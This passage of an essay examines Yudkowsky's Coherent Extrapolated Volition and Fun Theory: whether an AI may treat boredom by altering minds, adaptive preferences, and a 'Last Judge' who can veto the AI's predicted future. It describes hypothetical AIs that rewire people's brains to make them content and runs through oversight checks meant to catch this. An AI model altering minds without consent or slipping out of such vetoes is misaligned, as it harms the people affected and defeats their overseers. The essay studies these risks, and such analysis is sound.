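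Suppose Ruth refuses the first treatment because she thinks delight ought to fade. The AI could ask whether she would like hers to fade five weeks sooner. If not, she seems to think her delight already fades at exactly the right speed, which would be a remarkable coincidence, particularly if that speed evolved to help foragers choose fruit trees. She may have a reason for refusing, such as thinking that the treatment is risky or that slower fading would make her miss better opportunities. Bostrom and Ord's test is not meant to override reasons like these.

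In their second version, adapted here to Ruth, pollution is about to make everyone's pleasures fade faster, and doctors prevent this with a treatment that slows fading by the same amount. Years later the pollution clears, so pleasures now last longer than they used to. If Ruth wouldn't want the doctors to undo the treatment, her objection to slower fading was probably an objection to change. This reasoning works well for a few weeks of extra delight but less well for 17 years, because someone can reasonably dislike any change that large, in either direction.

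Another worry is that engineered contentment is only a preference changed to fit circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* suggested a story with an extreme case of this. Everybody goes into the same fiery pit after death, but God has altered the brains of the people marked for heaven so that they enjoy it. Those people would be perfectly content, and an AI that treated contentment as proof of success would conclude that they had been treated well.

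Elster distinguished the fox's adjustment, which happens without his awareness, from deliberately shaping one's own character. Ruth is not like the fox if she asked for her treatments, understood them and could have had an interesting life without them. One check is to offer people what they say they no longer want. A prisoner who claims to love his cell may leave as soon as someone unlocks the door. But this check doesn't work if an AI has altered his brain so that he loves the cell, because he will stay anyway. The AI would have to suspend the alteration for a while and ask him then.

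Yudkowsky advises trying to change people's surroundings before changing their minds. He argues in *31 Laws of Fun* that tampering with minds is harder and ethically riskier, and that whoever plans it soon goes beyond what they can imagine. Another strong reason is that tampering damages the evidence of what is wrong with people's lives. If Ruth is bored in her new house, the AI can learn from her complaint that something is wrong with the house or with how she spends her days. It can no longer learn this from her once it has reduced her capacity to complain.

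So the AI should first try the remedies that worked in the laboratory, such as variety and time between pleasures, and offer treatments only for the boredom that remains. There should be exceptions, because somebody with severe depression shouldn't have to wait for treatment while the AI tries changing their surroundings. But if better surroundings are enough for most people, premise four would matter only to the minority who needed treatment.

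### The Last Judge

All these tests assume that somebody can still refuse. Before starting the AI for good, its programmers might want to check that nothing had gone wrong in the future it predicted. Yudkowsky considered this and asked, "But should the past have a veto over the future?"

Yudkowsky imagined a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also abandon the project at any point before the final decision. But he would not let them adjust a running CEV to get a result they liked, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world.

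However, if programmers keep rejecting designs until they like the outcome, they are choosing humanity's future themselves. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which limits their choice to about 1.6 bits of information, compared with 4 bits for sixteen tries. He thought programmers should rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first try failed, and that anyone who needed more than three was incompetent.

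The judge's job is difficult if, as Yudkowsky thinks, something in any good future will horrify us. He considers this guaranteed because a future that improves on our morals will reject some of them. People might abolish private property, for instance, or copy everyone's mind into a computer, with or without their consent. He makes the same point in *31 Laws of Fun*, where he says Benjamin Franklin would find parts of our world delightful and other parts disgusting. A judge who stopped the AI at the first shock would therefore reject every good future along with the bad ones.

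But shock is still some evidence against a future. A reader of the Franklin example asked how we know the world has improved, since Franklin might be horrified by things that really are horrifying. Yudkowsky gives a hard case in which a future society lets babies follow their own wishes instead of growing into ordinary adults. The judge sees weeping parents and reads wise philosophical arguments for the policy. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but says that if he wrote down ten questions like it, he wouldn't get ten correct answers.

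A utopia that looked boring would be even harder to judge. Suppose the judge sees Ruth at 330, still delighted by a view she has had for years. That might be progress, or her case might be the same as Peer's except for the nicer view. The judge couldn't tell from a single glance, and would need to know how Ruth came to be like this, what else she does with her days and whether she can go back.

For the same reason, a judge who decides once for everybody protects people poorly from a slow change. People living through the change get a new chance to refuse at every step. Yudkowsky advised humanity to "Take it sloooow" after the arrival of superintelligence, and said he had become more careful about giving up parts of human nature.

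Repeated refusals also have a weakness, because people who have changed may no longer want to refuse. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity might deal with this by adopting a bill of rights that its descendants could never repeal, even if they changed their minds. He declined to write one into the initial dynamic because he expected at least three of any ten rights he chose to be wrong. A reasonable candidate would be a right to have any change to one's own mind reversed, which would let Ruth go back to being bored with the sea if she wanted to.
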